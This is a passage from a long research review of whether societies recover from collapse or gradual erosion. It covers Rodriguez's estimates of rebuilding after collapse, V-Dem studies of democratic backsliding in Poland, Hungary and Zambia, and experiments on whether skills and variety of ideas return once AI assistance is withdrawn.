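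### Why survivors might rebuild

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez considers extinction within a generation fairly unlikely even if a collapse killed 99.99% of people, which would leave about 800,000 survivors. She thinks the probability of extinction passes 50% only somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. People would have leftover food and tools at first, and one to two billion people alive today are subsistence farmers who already know how to grow their own food.

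Her central argument is that the survivors would be spread out. If eight million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that they all would is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the same 99% gives a 45% chance of extinction, but it is hard to see why a group that large would be so likely to die out.

People could survive a collapse without recovering from it. But Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, report Rodriguez's best guess that rebuilding today's technology would take a couple of thousand years at most. Survivors would know that farming and industry are possible, and they could take old machines apart to see how they worked. The population could also recover quickly. At the 1960s growth rate of about 2.2% a year, a population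 that had lost 90% of its members would return to its old size in roughly a century. At the slower rate of early farming societies, it would take about 240 years.

In a more detailed estimate, Rodriguez assumed that going from farming to industry would take 10,000 years on average if history were run again, or 90,000 years on a pessimistic view in which the British industrial revolution was a lucky accident. She then divided these figures by 3 to 90 to account for survivors' advantages over their ancestors, which gave 100 to 3,700 years in the first case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the second. Using the long survival of the genus *Homo*, she put the natural risk of extinction at less than 1 in 870,000 a year, so humanity would have a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering before something such as an asteroid ended it.

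The largest advantage in this estimate, a factor of 5 to 10, comes from institutions, norms and values that outlast the collapse, which Rodriguez called very speculative. Without it, survivors would rebuild between half and nine times as fast as humanity did originally. This factor is the one most in doubt after slow harm, because institutions would have weakened before the collapse. Survivors of a sudden pandemic might clearly remember how courts and schools should work even if most judges and teachers had died, but after sixty years of neglect few people might remember.

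Rodriguez later warned that parts of this research were probably substantially wrong, and she came to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely. Her main reason was that extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. In his chapter on recovery in the 2023 collection *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield also considers unrecoverable collapse unlikely but not impossible. He thinks it is more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world.

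### Why they might not

Davies argues that civilization would almost certainly revive after a global collapse, but that a technologically advanced one almost certainly would not. The reason, which Cooper also gives, is that the resources that were easiest to reach would be gone. Extracting what is left takes advanced equipment and a great deal of energy, which survivors would no longer have. Davies compares them to someone who breaks each rung of a ladder while climbing it and then falls off.

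This is a serious argument, but "almost certainly" seems too strong. Survivors would find much of the metal already refined, in ruins and landfills. They could use charcoal, water wheels and windmills for energy, though probably on a smaller scale. Nobody knows whether a society could reach modern industry from there, since none has tried it without cheap fossil fuels.

The single industrial revolution is also hard to interpret. It happened in Britain and spread, which could mean that the conditions for it are extremely rare. But once British methods were spreading, no other country could industrialize independently, so we would see only one industrial revolution even if others had been a century away. Farming, by contrast, began separately in several parts of the world, which is good evidence that people would take it up again in a suitable climate.

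Survivors of a global collapse would also lack outside help. Davies discusses Tainter's argument that when a complex society fails near others in better condition, its neighbors usually step in. Davies gives the example of the Arabs, who revived complex societies in the Middle East and Iran after the crisis of the sixth century. Outside knowledge can also greatly speed up development. According to Jehn, China took only about 50 years to cut the share of its workforce in farming from around 80% to 25%, using technology that already existed elsewhere. After a global collapse, survivors would have to rely on books and ruins instead of foreign engineers.

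Books may not be enough if very few people are left to use them. Wiblin and Harris report Rodriguez's examples of small populations that apparently lost basic skills, including a group of Tasmanians who could no longer make fire. Most learners are slightly worse than their teachers. A large population will still produce a few who are better, but a small one may not, in which case the skill gets worse with each generation.

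If Davies is right, the survivors would live like people in the free farming towns that never regain industry. The collapse and self-correction criteria can classify that case differently, and archaeological evidence can't settle which criterion is right.

### Does global interconnection change the lesson?

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past collapses were neither extinction nor permanent by pointing to how tightly connected today's world is. She gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one place and disrupted economies and supply chains almost everywhere.

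The objection is only partly right about history, because some collapses were permanent for the societies that went through them. The cities of the Classic Maya declined in the eighth and ninth centuries. A simpler successor grew up in Yucatan, but Davies notes that the older civilization never revived. Rodriguez agrees that many societies never recovered. Humanity as a whole did well because its many different groups were spread over the planet and faced different pressures. Past collapses were not existential largely because they were local. This supports Kasirzadeh's reply, since a global collapse would leave no unaffected societies to carry on.

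Like the 2040 scenario, though, the reply explains how a collapse could reach everyone but not why nobody could rebuild. COVID-19 shows how fast disruption can spread, but trade and travel largely returned within a few years. The connections that spread a collapse would also break as it went on. Once international trade and power grids had failed, a bank failure in London would no longer affect farmers in New Zealand. They would be poorer, but their prospects would again depend mostly on local conditions, as people's did for most of history.

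Each of Rodriguez's 800 groups is almost certain to fail, but if they fail independently, the chance that they all fail is only about 1 in 3,000. If there is also a 5% chance of a common cause that would make every group fail, the chance is at least 5%, however many groups there are. The same reasoning applies to rebuilding. A convincing case for unrecoverable collapse therefore has to identify a cause that continues to affect everyone after the connections have gone, and Kasirzadeh's argument still needs one. Candidates include exhausted fuels, a changed climate, and the loss of the same skills in every country, if AI had replaced the people who practiced them.

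Davies thinks that interconnection makes a global society richer and more inventive, and so less likely to collapse, but would make a collapse much worse if it came. The nearest precedent is the period from 1914 to 1945, which Davies regards as the first truly global crisis, and which included two world wars and the breakdown of the international monetary system. The world recovered, and the United States, which had suffered less than most countries, played a leading role. That is mildly encouraging, but it is only one case, and even then part of the world could help the rest.

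This offers little reassurance about gradual disempowerment, because the argument that survivors would become independent of one another assumes that a collapse breaks the links between them. If people lose their influence while the economy keeps running, those links remain, and every country may stay under the same pressure to delegate to AI.

### Only a species that has recovered can study the record

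A more general reason to be careful with humanity's record of recovery is that nobody could have observed a record of permanent failure. If a prehistoric disaster had permanently reduced humanity to a few bands of foragers, there would be no archaeologists to study the record.

Suppose humanity has been through five global crises. One hypothesis is that it had a 99% chance of recovering from each, and another is that it had a 50% chance. The probability of five recoveries in a row is 95% on the first hypothesis and 3% on the second, so an unbroken record would normally favor the first by about 30 to 1. But if researchers exist only where humanity recovered every time, they will always find five recoveries, whichever hypothesis is true, so the record favors neither hypothesis.

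Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to reason. Some think our existence is itself evidence that recovery is easy, because researchers are more likely to exist if it is. On that view, the 30 to 1 ratio applies again.

The effect is strongest for global crises and the natural risk of extinction. Wiblin and Harris report Rodriguez's argument that the natural risk must be low, since otherwise humans would probably not have lasted for 100,000 to a million years. But any humans who could make this argument would have a long history behind them, even if the risk were high. We can check the argument against species that did not have to survive for us to exist. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which also suggests a low natural risk over a few thousand years of rebuilding. We can't infer from this whether the rebuilding would succeed, since no other mammal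 has had an industry to rebuild.

Our own survival distorts the evidence from local collapses much less, because people elsewhere can study them whether or not the society recovered. We know about the Maya cities that nobody reoccupied, and the 154 downturns in the radiocarbon study include many incomplete recoveries. But this evidence comes from single regions, while the existential question concerns the whole world.

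The industrial revolution has the same problem, since anyone able to study the question scientifically lives after one, however rare such revolutions are. Its timing is more informative. Suppose farming societies could have continued for a million years. If industrialization were extremely unlikely but happened anyway, it would have been about equally likely to come at any point in that period, so the chance of its coming in the first 10,000 years would be only about 1%. If industrialization takes 10,000 years on average, that chance is about 63%. It came roughly 10,000 years after farming began, so it was probably not extremely unlikely. But the first industrial revolution had coal near the surface, and a second could be much less likely.

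## Data on whether democracies recover from gradual erosion

Political scientists have scored whether people could change their rulers in most of the world's countries since 1900. Radiocarbon dates can't show this, although they can show whether a population returned. Democracies now tend to erode over several years. An elected government passes laws, fills posts and moves budgets in ways that weaken the courts, newspapers and elections people would use to stop it, and each step may look like ordinary politics. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 countries were becoming less democratic in 2025, and that 32 of their governments had stepped up media censorship. This erosion is the closest well-recorded parallel to a society losing its ability to correct itself, although the cause is a government and not AI.

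Slow erosion also makes it hard for people to agree that anything is wrong. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) describes a 2010 Turkish referendum on 26 constitutional amendments that voters had to accept or reject together. Most were uncontroversial reforms, but several opened the way for the government to pack the courts. Many supporters of democracy voted for the package under the motto "Insufficient but Yes", while others saw an imminent and perhaps irreversible threat.

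### How many declines turn around

Most of the numbers come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which more than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate countries. Its electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers fair elections, free expression and freedom of association. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2025) used the index in *When autocratization is reversed* to identify 102 "U-turns", or declines that were reversed, between 1900 and 2023. Nord reports in a presentation of the results that there were 198 declines in that period, so 52% were reversed. The share is 73% for the last 30 years.

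A decline counts if the score falls by at least 0.10. It becomes a U-turn if a rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years of the end of the fall, a rule detailed in the 2024 working paper. In the published count, 70 of the 102 episodes ended with democracy restored, meaning the score finished less than 0.10 from where it started, and another 22 ended at least 0.10 above the starting score. The average episode lasted eight years from the first fall to the end of the rise.

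This is encouraging, but some of the cases have little to do with gradual erosion. The 102 include military coups and wartime occupations, such as the German occupation of the Netherlands, as well as autocracies that became harsher and then relaxed. Argentina had five U-turns between 1930 and 1974. Two of them, under Juan Perón's influence, counted as improvements or restorations, and in one of these the score rose from 0.10 to 0.40, still well short of democracy. Counting episodes also gives more weight to unstable countries, because a country that repeatedly breaks down and recovers adds a success each time, while one that breaks down and never recovers adds a single failure.

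Another problem with the figure for recent decades is that it leaves out declines still in progress. In the working paper, which has data to 2022, 32 of the 46 finished declines since the mid-1990s were reversed, or 70%, and another 40 declines had not finished. The share would be 37% if none of those 40 reversed and 84% if they all did.

A decline that did not count as a U-turn could still be reversed later. Argentina's last military dictatorship took power in 1976 and gave way to democracy in 1983, but this was not a U-turn because the gap between the decline and the recovery was six years, and the rule allows at most five. The working paper gives Pinochet's Chile and Marcos's Philippines as examples of durable autocracy, yet both countries later became democracies. The 52% therefore covers only quick reversals, and the share of countries that eventually recovered must be higher.

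### How long the recoveries last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, used an earlier version of the same data to check whether countries that had returned to democracy, with a score of at least 0.5, held their new level for five years. Before 1994, 81.8% did. Since then, only Mali and Malawi have, and neither was still a democracy in the sixth year. Their finding that nearly 90% of recent recoveries failed comes from this test.

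The accepted manuscript gives 19 cases before 1994 and 21 after, but two out of 21 is 9.5%, not the reported 10.5%. Both reported percentages fit 9 out of 11 before 1994 and 2 out of 19 after. Those cases add up to 30, which is also the number left after subtracting the 38 U-turns that ended without democracy from the original 68. Bianchi and colleagues note that five of the later recoveries finished in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to know whether they would last. Without those five, the later failure rate is 86% if the total was 19, or 88% if it was 21. Recoveries that finished between 2018 and 2021 also had less than five years of data, although some may already have failed.

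"Failed" is a strong word for what they measured. A country counts as failed if its score drops by more than 0.05 within five years, which is half the fall that Nord and colleagues require to call something a decline. A country could slip from 0.75 to 0.69 and count as failed while remaining a democracy. The sample also seems to leave out recoveries that ended well above their starting level, which may be the most durable ones.

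The contrast with the period before 1994 is striking but is based on only about 11 early cases. Some of these were probably European countries that regained democracy when an occupying army left. Such a country has much less to repair than one whose own elected government rewrote the laws.

### Declines that take at least five years

Somer and McCoy's sample is the closest match to slow harm because it excludes sudden breakdowns. It includes countries whose score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell continuously for at least five years and by at least 0.1 in total, but no faster than 0.084 a year, the average drop after a coup. The index covers courts, civil liberties and checks on the executive as well as elections. Twenty-five countries have met these conditions since 1990.

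Only four of the 25 countries had regained their original score: Sri Lanka, Czechia, Poland and Guatemala. Of these, only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years. Nine countries were still eroding, six had begun to recover and then slipped back, and six had only recently begun to recover. So 16 of the 25 (64%) had at least started to recover at some point, which is much closer to the share of U-turns.

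Other researchers would choose somewhat different countries. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman, 2025) compares two lists of backsliding democracies, one based on significant falls from a country's peak score and the other on falls in measures of accountability. The lists differ on only three countries (Greece, Russia and South Africa), but often on dates. Poland's decline runs from 2016 to 2017 on one list and from 2015 to 2022 on the other. The choice of countries therefore seems to matter less than the choice of starting point, which sets the level a country has to regain.

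### How all three findings can be true

This example uses an imaginary country that, for simplicity, always has the same score on both V-Dem indexes. Its score falls from 0.70 to 0.45 over eight years, then climbs to 0.62 after voters remove the government. Three years later it has slipped to 0.56.

Nord and colleagues would count this as a U-turn that restored democracy, because the rise ended only 0.08 below the starting score. Bianchi and colleagues would count it as a failed recovery, because the score then fell by 0.06. Somer and McCoy would say it never recovered, because the score never got back to 0.70.

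Small changes to the rules would reverse these verdicts. If Nord and colleagues had measured the country three years later, they would have found it 0.14 below its starting score and no longer counted it as restored. If Bianchi and colleagues had allowed a fall of 0.10, they would have counted the recovery as lasting. Somer and McCoy would also have reversed their verdict, at least until the country slipped, if they had accepted a score within 0.10 of the original.

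The published results differ for the same reasons, and also because the studies cover different cases:

| Cases | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finished declines of any kind, 1900–2023 | The score turns and rises by at least 0.10 | 102 of 198 (52%) |
| The same declines | It also ends near or above its old level | 92 of 198 (46%) |
| Returns to democracy since 1994 | The regained level holds for five years | 2 of 19 (11%) |
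| Countries with slow declines since 1990 | A recovery has at least begun | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| The same countries | The original score has returned | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| The same countries | It has lasted more than five years | 1 of 25 (4%) |

The last two rows would show higher recovery rates if they left out unfinished cases, as the first row does. Of the ten countries that had either recovered or tried to and slipped back, four had recovered.

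Zambia's democracy began to decline in 2011 and had broken down by 2013. The opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema won the presidency in 2021, and by 2022 the country was a democracy again. Nord and colleagues cite Zambia as a case that shows decline can be reversed. But the new government then put pressure on its critics, and *Democracy Report 2026* narrowly classifies Zambia as an autocracy again in 2025. Zambia still counts as a U-turn under V-Dem's rules.

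These results suggest that recovery from slow harm in general usually remains possible for some years, but that full and lasting recovery is uncommon. The rarity of lasting recovery is weaker evidence of existential catastrophe than it may seem. A country that repeatedly declines and recovers is in poor condition, but its people can still change course.

### What a defeated government leaves behind

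Poland shows why removing the cause of a decline may not undo it. The Law and Justice party (PiS) won power there in 2015. Bianchi and colleagues recount that a January 2016 law let the treasury minister hire and fire the heads of public radio and television, and that dozens of journalists and managers soon lost their jobs or resigned under pressure. PiS also refused to recognize judges whom the outgoing government had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws, and used its majority to install loyalists instead.

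A coalition led by Donald Tusk defeated PiS in the 2023 election, but the judges stayed and obstructed Tusk's attempt to make the public media less political. When parliament passed two government bills to overhaul the Tribunal, President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, tried to block them using his veto and the Tribunal itself. A candidate backed by PiS won the next presidential election in June 2025, so Tusk's opponents kept the veto.

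This is a milder form of hysteresis than the worst case in the mathematical models, where capacity keeps shrinking. Tribunal judges serve nine-year terms, so a government that stays in office long enough can lawfully replace them all. But voters may lose patience first, especially if those judges prevent the government from keeping its promises.

Sources disagree on whether Poland has recovered. Somer and McCoy include it among the four countries that regained their original score, but *Democracy Report 2026* puts its 2025 score below its 2015 level, despite a rise of 0.228 since 2022. The two sources may have used different starting years. V-Dem also revises all its past scores every year, and Somer and McCoy used the previous year's edition of the data. On the newer figures, there might be only three full recoveries.

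Bianchi and colleagues identify a second kind of lasting damage, which is that new governments may like the powers they inherit. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 after promising to limit its powers. Three years later he dismissed the prime minister and tried to install Mahinda Rajapaksa, the president he had defeated. Hichilema's government in Zambia began by decriminalizing criticism of the president, but later prevented opposition parties from organizing and brought in intrusive cybercrime laws. In such cases voters have replaced the leader, but the government still has too much power.

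Sri Lanka is also the only sustained success in Somer and McCoy's sample. The two accounts can both be true if the country's score started low enough that even a disappointing government could stay above it.

### Why some countries recovered

In most recent U-turns, some institution still worked well enough for people to use it. In their 2025 V-Dem Institute policy brief, *U-Turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience*, Nord and Lindberg stress independent courts and elections that the opposition could still win. Fair elections and the bodies that run them played a part in almost half of the U-turns since 2000. Opposition parties often had to form a broad coalition, as in Poland. Mass protests sometimes helped, but they could also provoke more repression.

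Democracies often recovered even after breaking down completely. Of 99 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, roughly 80% led to breakdown, but 46% of the 99 broke down and then reversed. These recoveries tended to come early, with the decline stopping after about four years on average and improvement beginning after about six.

Nord and Lindberg also report that no democracy, with the possible exception of Bolivia, has fully recovered from a breakdown after more than ten years of decline, and they conclude that reversal then becomes "close to impossible". This would be important evidence about slow harm if a decade of decline itself made recovery nearly impossible. But the same pattern could appear if the countries most likely to recover do so early, leaving mostly countries that were always unlikely to. Suppose half of all declining countries have a 20% chance of turning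 around each year and the other half have a 2% chance. At first, 11% turn around each year. After ten years, nearly 90% of those still declining belong to the second group, and the rate has dropped to about 4%, although no country's own chance has changed.

Hungary is now a test of the ten-year pattern. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed for 16 years and built a system meant to outlast its time in office. Somer and McCoy still listed Hungary among the eroding democracies in early April 2026. That month, Péter Magyar's new Tisza party defeated Fidesz and won more than two thirds of the seats in parliament. Hungarians could still remove their government without bloodshed, which Popper thought was most important.

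It is too early to call Hungary's change of government a democratic recovery. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, judges its first four months mostly good. The government has closed an office that Fidesz used to intimidate independent organizations and set up an agency to recover stolen public assets, though recovering them will probably take a long time. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, considers undoing the damage harder than winning the election.

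Magyar has far more power to repair the state than Tusk because his two-thirds majority can change the constitution. OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) credits that majority, along with high public trust, for the speed of the changes. The majority also makes it easier to repeat the old mistake. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) called his move to dismiss two senior officials from the Orbán years perilous but necessary. Poland's government has mostly had to work around its opponents' vetoes, while Hungary's can remove them. Over the next few years, the two countries may show whether having too little power or too much is the greater obstacle to recovery.

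### From single countries to the whole world

Every case in these studies is a country, and countries can get help from abroad. Foreign armies restored several democracies after the Second World War. More recently, diplomatic pressure and support for local groups contributed to many U-turns, though Nord and Lindberg think such help works only where strong democratic forces already exist. By 2015, governments and international bodies were spending more than $10 billion a year on democracy assistance, according to Bianchi and colleagues, who say the funding has since dropped substantially. Hungary's new government is joining the European Union's anti-corruption prosecutor, which it can do only because that institution survived outside Hungary.

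If democracy eroded everywhere at once, there would be no such outsiders, so a country's chance of recovery may depend on how many others are declining. Erosion is far from universal, with 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, but the declining countries now include the United States, the United Kingdom and seven members of the European Union.

The record is also too short to establish permanence, since even a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling each year would have a 37% chance of lasting a century. Most regimes that looked permanent in the 20th century lasted far less than a century, but none of their rulers had AI, which might have helped them keep power permanently.

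## Experiments and field studies: do skills and variety return when AI is removed?

Researchers have taken AI away from individuals, usually after minutes or months of use, and tested what they could still do. Nobody can yet measure how a whole society would cope, because no country has depended on AI for a generation and then given it up. The skills tested, such as adding fractions or spotting growths in the colon, are also much narrower than those needed to run a civilization. But many accounts of slow harm assume that people who hand their work to machines lose the ability to do it and can't easily get it back, and these studies are the most direct test of that assumption.

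### Dependence, decay and failure to relearn

Suppose a translator uses AI every day for two years, until the service shuts down. The next week she translates more slowly than she did the week before. This shows she depended on AI, but she may be as fast as she was before she started using it. If she is slower than she was two years ago, her skill has decayed. If she is still slower after six months of translating unaided, practice has not restored the skill, and the loss may be permanent. Only this failure to relearn bears directly on irreversibility, though dependence and decay are easy to mistake for permanent loss.

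Telling them apart takes three measurements. Let B be someone's unaided performance before using AI, W their unaided performance when AI is withdrawn, and R their performance after a period of practice without it. The decay is B − W, and the share of it that practice restores is

(R − W)/(B − W).

If a translator produced 100 pages a month before using AI, 80 just after losing access to it and 95 six months later, she has regained three quarters of her lost output. Researchers also need a comparison group that never used AI, because people's skills can improve or decline for other reasons.

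A student who has used AI from the first lesson has no earlier skill to lose. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol call this never-skilling. They distinguish it from deskilling, the loss of an ability someone already had, and from mis-skilling, in which people absorb the AI's mistakes. *AI as Teammate* (2026), an article on medical training, treats deskilling as in principle the easiest of the three to fix, because people can go back to the practice that AI displaced. This is plausible, but confirming it would take a study that found a loss of skill and then measured R.

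### Learners who lose their assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In the second, 667 people first solved three easy fraction problems alone. About half then worked through 11 more with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it would give the answer if asked, while the control group worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone tried three final problems. The former AI users solved 71% of these and the control group 77%.

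The first experiment found a much wider gap, 57% against 74%. However, it excluded people who did badly in the practice stage, which weak participants with AI could pass by copying answers. This may have left more weak participants in the AI group, so the second experiment, which used a pretest without AI, is better evidence.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. The 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use it, though, so this doesn't prove that hints are harmless. Those who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89%, well above the control group. This suggests that they were already more able or motivated, even though the pretest showed no significant difference.

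Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. The people who had asked for answers also skipped more of the final problems than the control group (13% against 7%), so part of the drop was probably a loss of patience. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, and they might have tried harder if it had. The experiment is good evidence that people quickly come to depend on an assistant, but weak evidence that their skills decay.

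Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied never-skilling. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to write code using an unfamiliar software library. On a quiz a few minutes later, those with an AI assistant averaged 50% and those without averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need to check an AI's work. The programmers who only asked the assistant about concepts were among those who did well, but there were just seven of them. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary of the experiment, leaves open whether a quiz taken so soon predicts long-term skill.

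In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), talking to an AI made people less likely to believe false news stories, but they did not learn to spot such stories by themselves.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a larger trial with nearly 1,000 high school students, covering about 15% of the math curriculum in three grades. Some students used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others used GPT Tutor, which had instructions meant to protect learning. GPT Base improved performance during practice by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. After losing access, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than students who had never had AI, while GPT Tutor avoided most of this harm. Both tutors ran on GPT-4, so the harm came largely from how the tutor behaved.

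These students learned less than their classmates, which is different from losing something they knew. They could presumably still learn the material, although the trial did not test this.

Records from ordinary coursework fit the same pattern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, students finished math word problems faster when unsupervised and did worse on them in supervised tests without AI. The system retested students on randomly chosen old questions, which makes the measure of retention more reliable. But AI use was not randomly assigned, so other changes in those years could explain part of the decline.

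Other experiments have found no harm, or even a benefit. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. Some of that advantage remained a week later. Students who had used AI may have broken the rules more often on the first test, which would inflate the early gain. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that earlier AI use hurt people's performance just after they lost access to it, and people with less education did slightly better.

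The conflict is smaller than it looks. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) argues that handing over a task is different from handing over the practice that builds a skill. People who used AI for explanations often learned as much as others or more, while those who let it do the exercises learned less.

### Two halves of an experiment on doctors

The best-known evidence of decay in professionals' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the colon with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, so never-skilling can't explain the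 result.

Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, when the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

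*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections that the patients in the two periods differed, that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. The first is only partly convincing. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The result also held after adjustment for age and sex.

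The evidence from other measures is also mixed. Adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%. This is almost the same proportional drop as in the main result, and it only just misses statistical significance. But doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so whatever they missed was probably less dangerous.

The comparison was also between autumn and winter in a single country. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal differences or other trends could explain the decline and identifies no other direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians.

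The doctors in Poland kept using AI on other days, so the study couldn't show what happens after it is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did remove it. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Their measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

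| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the average colonoscopy in the last phase came about four months after the average one with AI, a far longer follow-up than in most of the learning experiments.

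In the Norwegian study, Pedersen and colleagues estimated that the odds of experienced doctors finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier level (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), without adjusting for differences between patients. The Polish estimate, which does adjust for them, is 0.69. This is below the Norwegian interval, but the two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian interval is still compatible with a substantial loss, since its lower end corresponds to a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%.

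Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary and would have disappeared once AI was removed. Their own Norwegian study can't confirm this, because it tested doctors before AI was introduced and after it was removed, but not without AI during the period when they were using it. Skills might have dipped and recovered, or they might never have dipped. The Polish study tested doctors before AI and without it during the period of use, but not after it was removed. We would know much more if the same doctors had been tested at all three points.

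The Norwegian result has other limitations. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it very little. The study had no comparison group, and the less experienced doctors gained more than a year of ordinary practice during it, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Training with AI may even improve trainees' later work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors' later independent work and found better quality among those who had trained with AI. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees who practiced stitching kidney wounds while an AI showed them an expert's movements continued to outperform other trainees when tested without guidance.

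### Does practice bring a lost skill back?

None of the AI studies described here tests whether people fail to relearn skills they lost through using AI, though such a study may exist elsewhere. The test would have to find a loss of skill, have the same people practice without AI, and measure how much skill came back. Pedersen and colleagues came closest, by tracking months of unaided work, but they found no loss. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence that skill loss from AI is irreversible, and hardly any that it is reversible.

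Research on ordinary breaks from practice offers indirect evidence. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. None had practiced for more than an hour in between. The median time for the task rose from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes, errors rose from 42 to 56, and a quality score fell from 9 to 7 out of 12. Even so, the students kept about three quarters of the speed they had gained on the course.

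After a break of about five minutes, the students did the task again. They regained almost all of their lost speed but only about half of the lost quality, and they still made a few more errors than after the course. One attempt of about half an hour therefore undid much of a year's decay. Part of that decay may not have been real, because the students had warmed up before the earlier tests but not before the one a year later.

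People seem to relearn a simple skill much faster than they first learned it. If that also holds after years of relying on AI, an individual's loss of skill will usually be reversible. But Schildt and colleagues caution that skills for harder tasks might not return as easily, and a year is short compared with a career. People who never learned a skill don't have the advantage of faster relearning, so never-skilling could be the more serious problem even though it causes no visible decline.

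### Do people's ideas become varied again?

A society also needs some variety of ideas to correct itself, because somebody has to think of the alternative. Qiu and colleagues modeled how a shared AI could lock a group into one belief, but they had no data on what happens when people stop using it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides some data on this from an experiment with 61 university students.

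On the first day, every student did two creative tasks alone, such as listing unusual uses for a household object. For the next five days, about half of them had ChatGPT's help. Everyone then worked alone again on day 7 and day 30. The students with ChatGPT had more creative ideas while they used it, then returned to about the level of the control group. The improvement depended on having ChatGPT, but using it did not reduce their own skill.

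To measure variety, Liu, Zhou and colleagues used software that scores how close two answers are in meaning, with higher scores for closer answers. These are the average scores for the task of listing uses:

| Day | Control group | ChatGPT group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| 6 (last day with ChatGPT) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 7 (no AI) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 30 (no AI) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

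The paper concludes that homogeneity persists. The gap was still statistically significant on day 30, but it was only 40% of the gap on day 6, so most of the lost variety had returned. Oddly, the gap doubled between day 7 and day 30. The students may have kept using ChatGPT in their own time, or the change may be noise, since the last test was a single task about uses for a sponge. It would take several tests over a longer period to show whether a small gap lasts.

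Someone who has forgotten fractions can relearn them by practicing alone, but no one can restore a group's lost variety by working harder. Variety usually returns through people who think differently, such as newcomers or those who never used the tool. The experiment had 30 such people in its control group, but there might be few left if nearly everyone used similar models for most of their lives.

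How much this matters also depends on the models. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024) found that AI suggestions made people's short stories better but more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether this sameness will last or will pass as the technology matures. If later models offer more varied ideas, people could regain variety without giving up AI.

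### When a whole country lost ChatGPT

In spring 2023, Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority ordered restrictions. This was an unusual chance to study how a country responds to suddenly losing an AI tool, and the results show that early numbers should be treated with caution.

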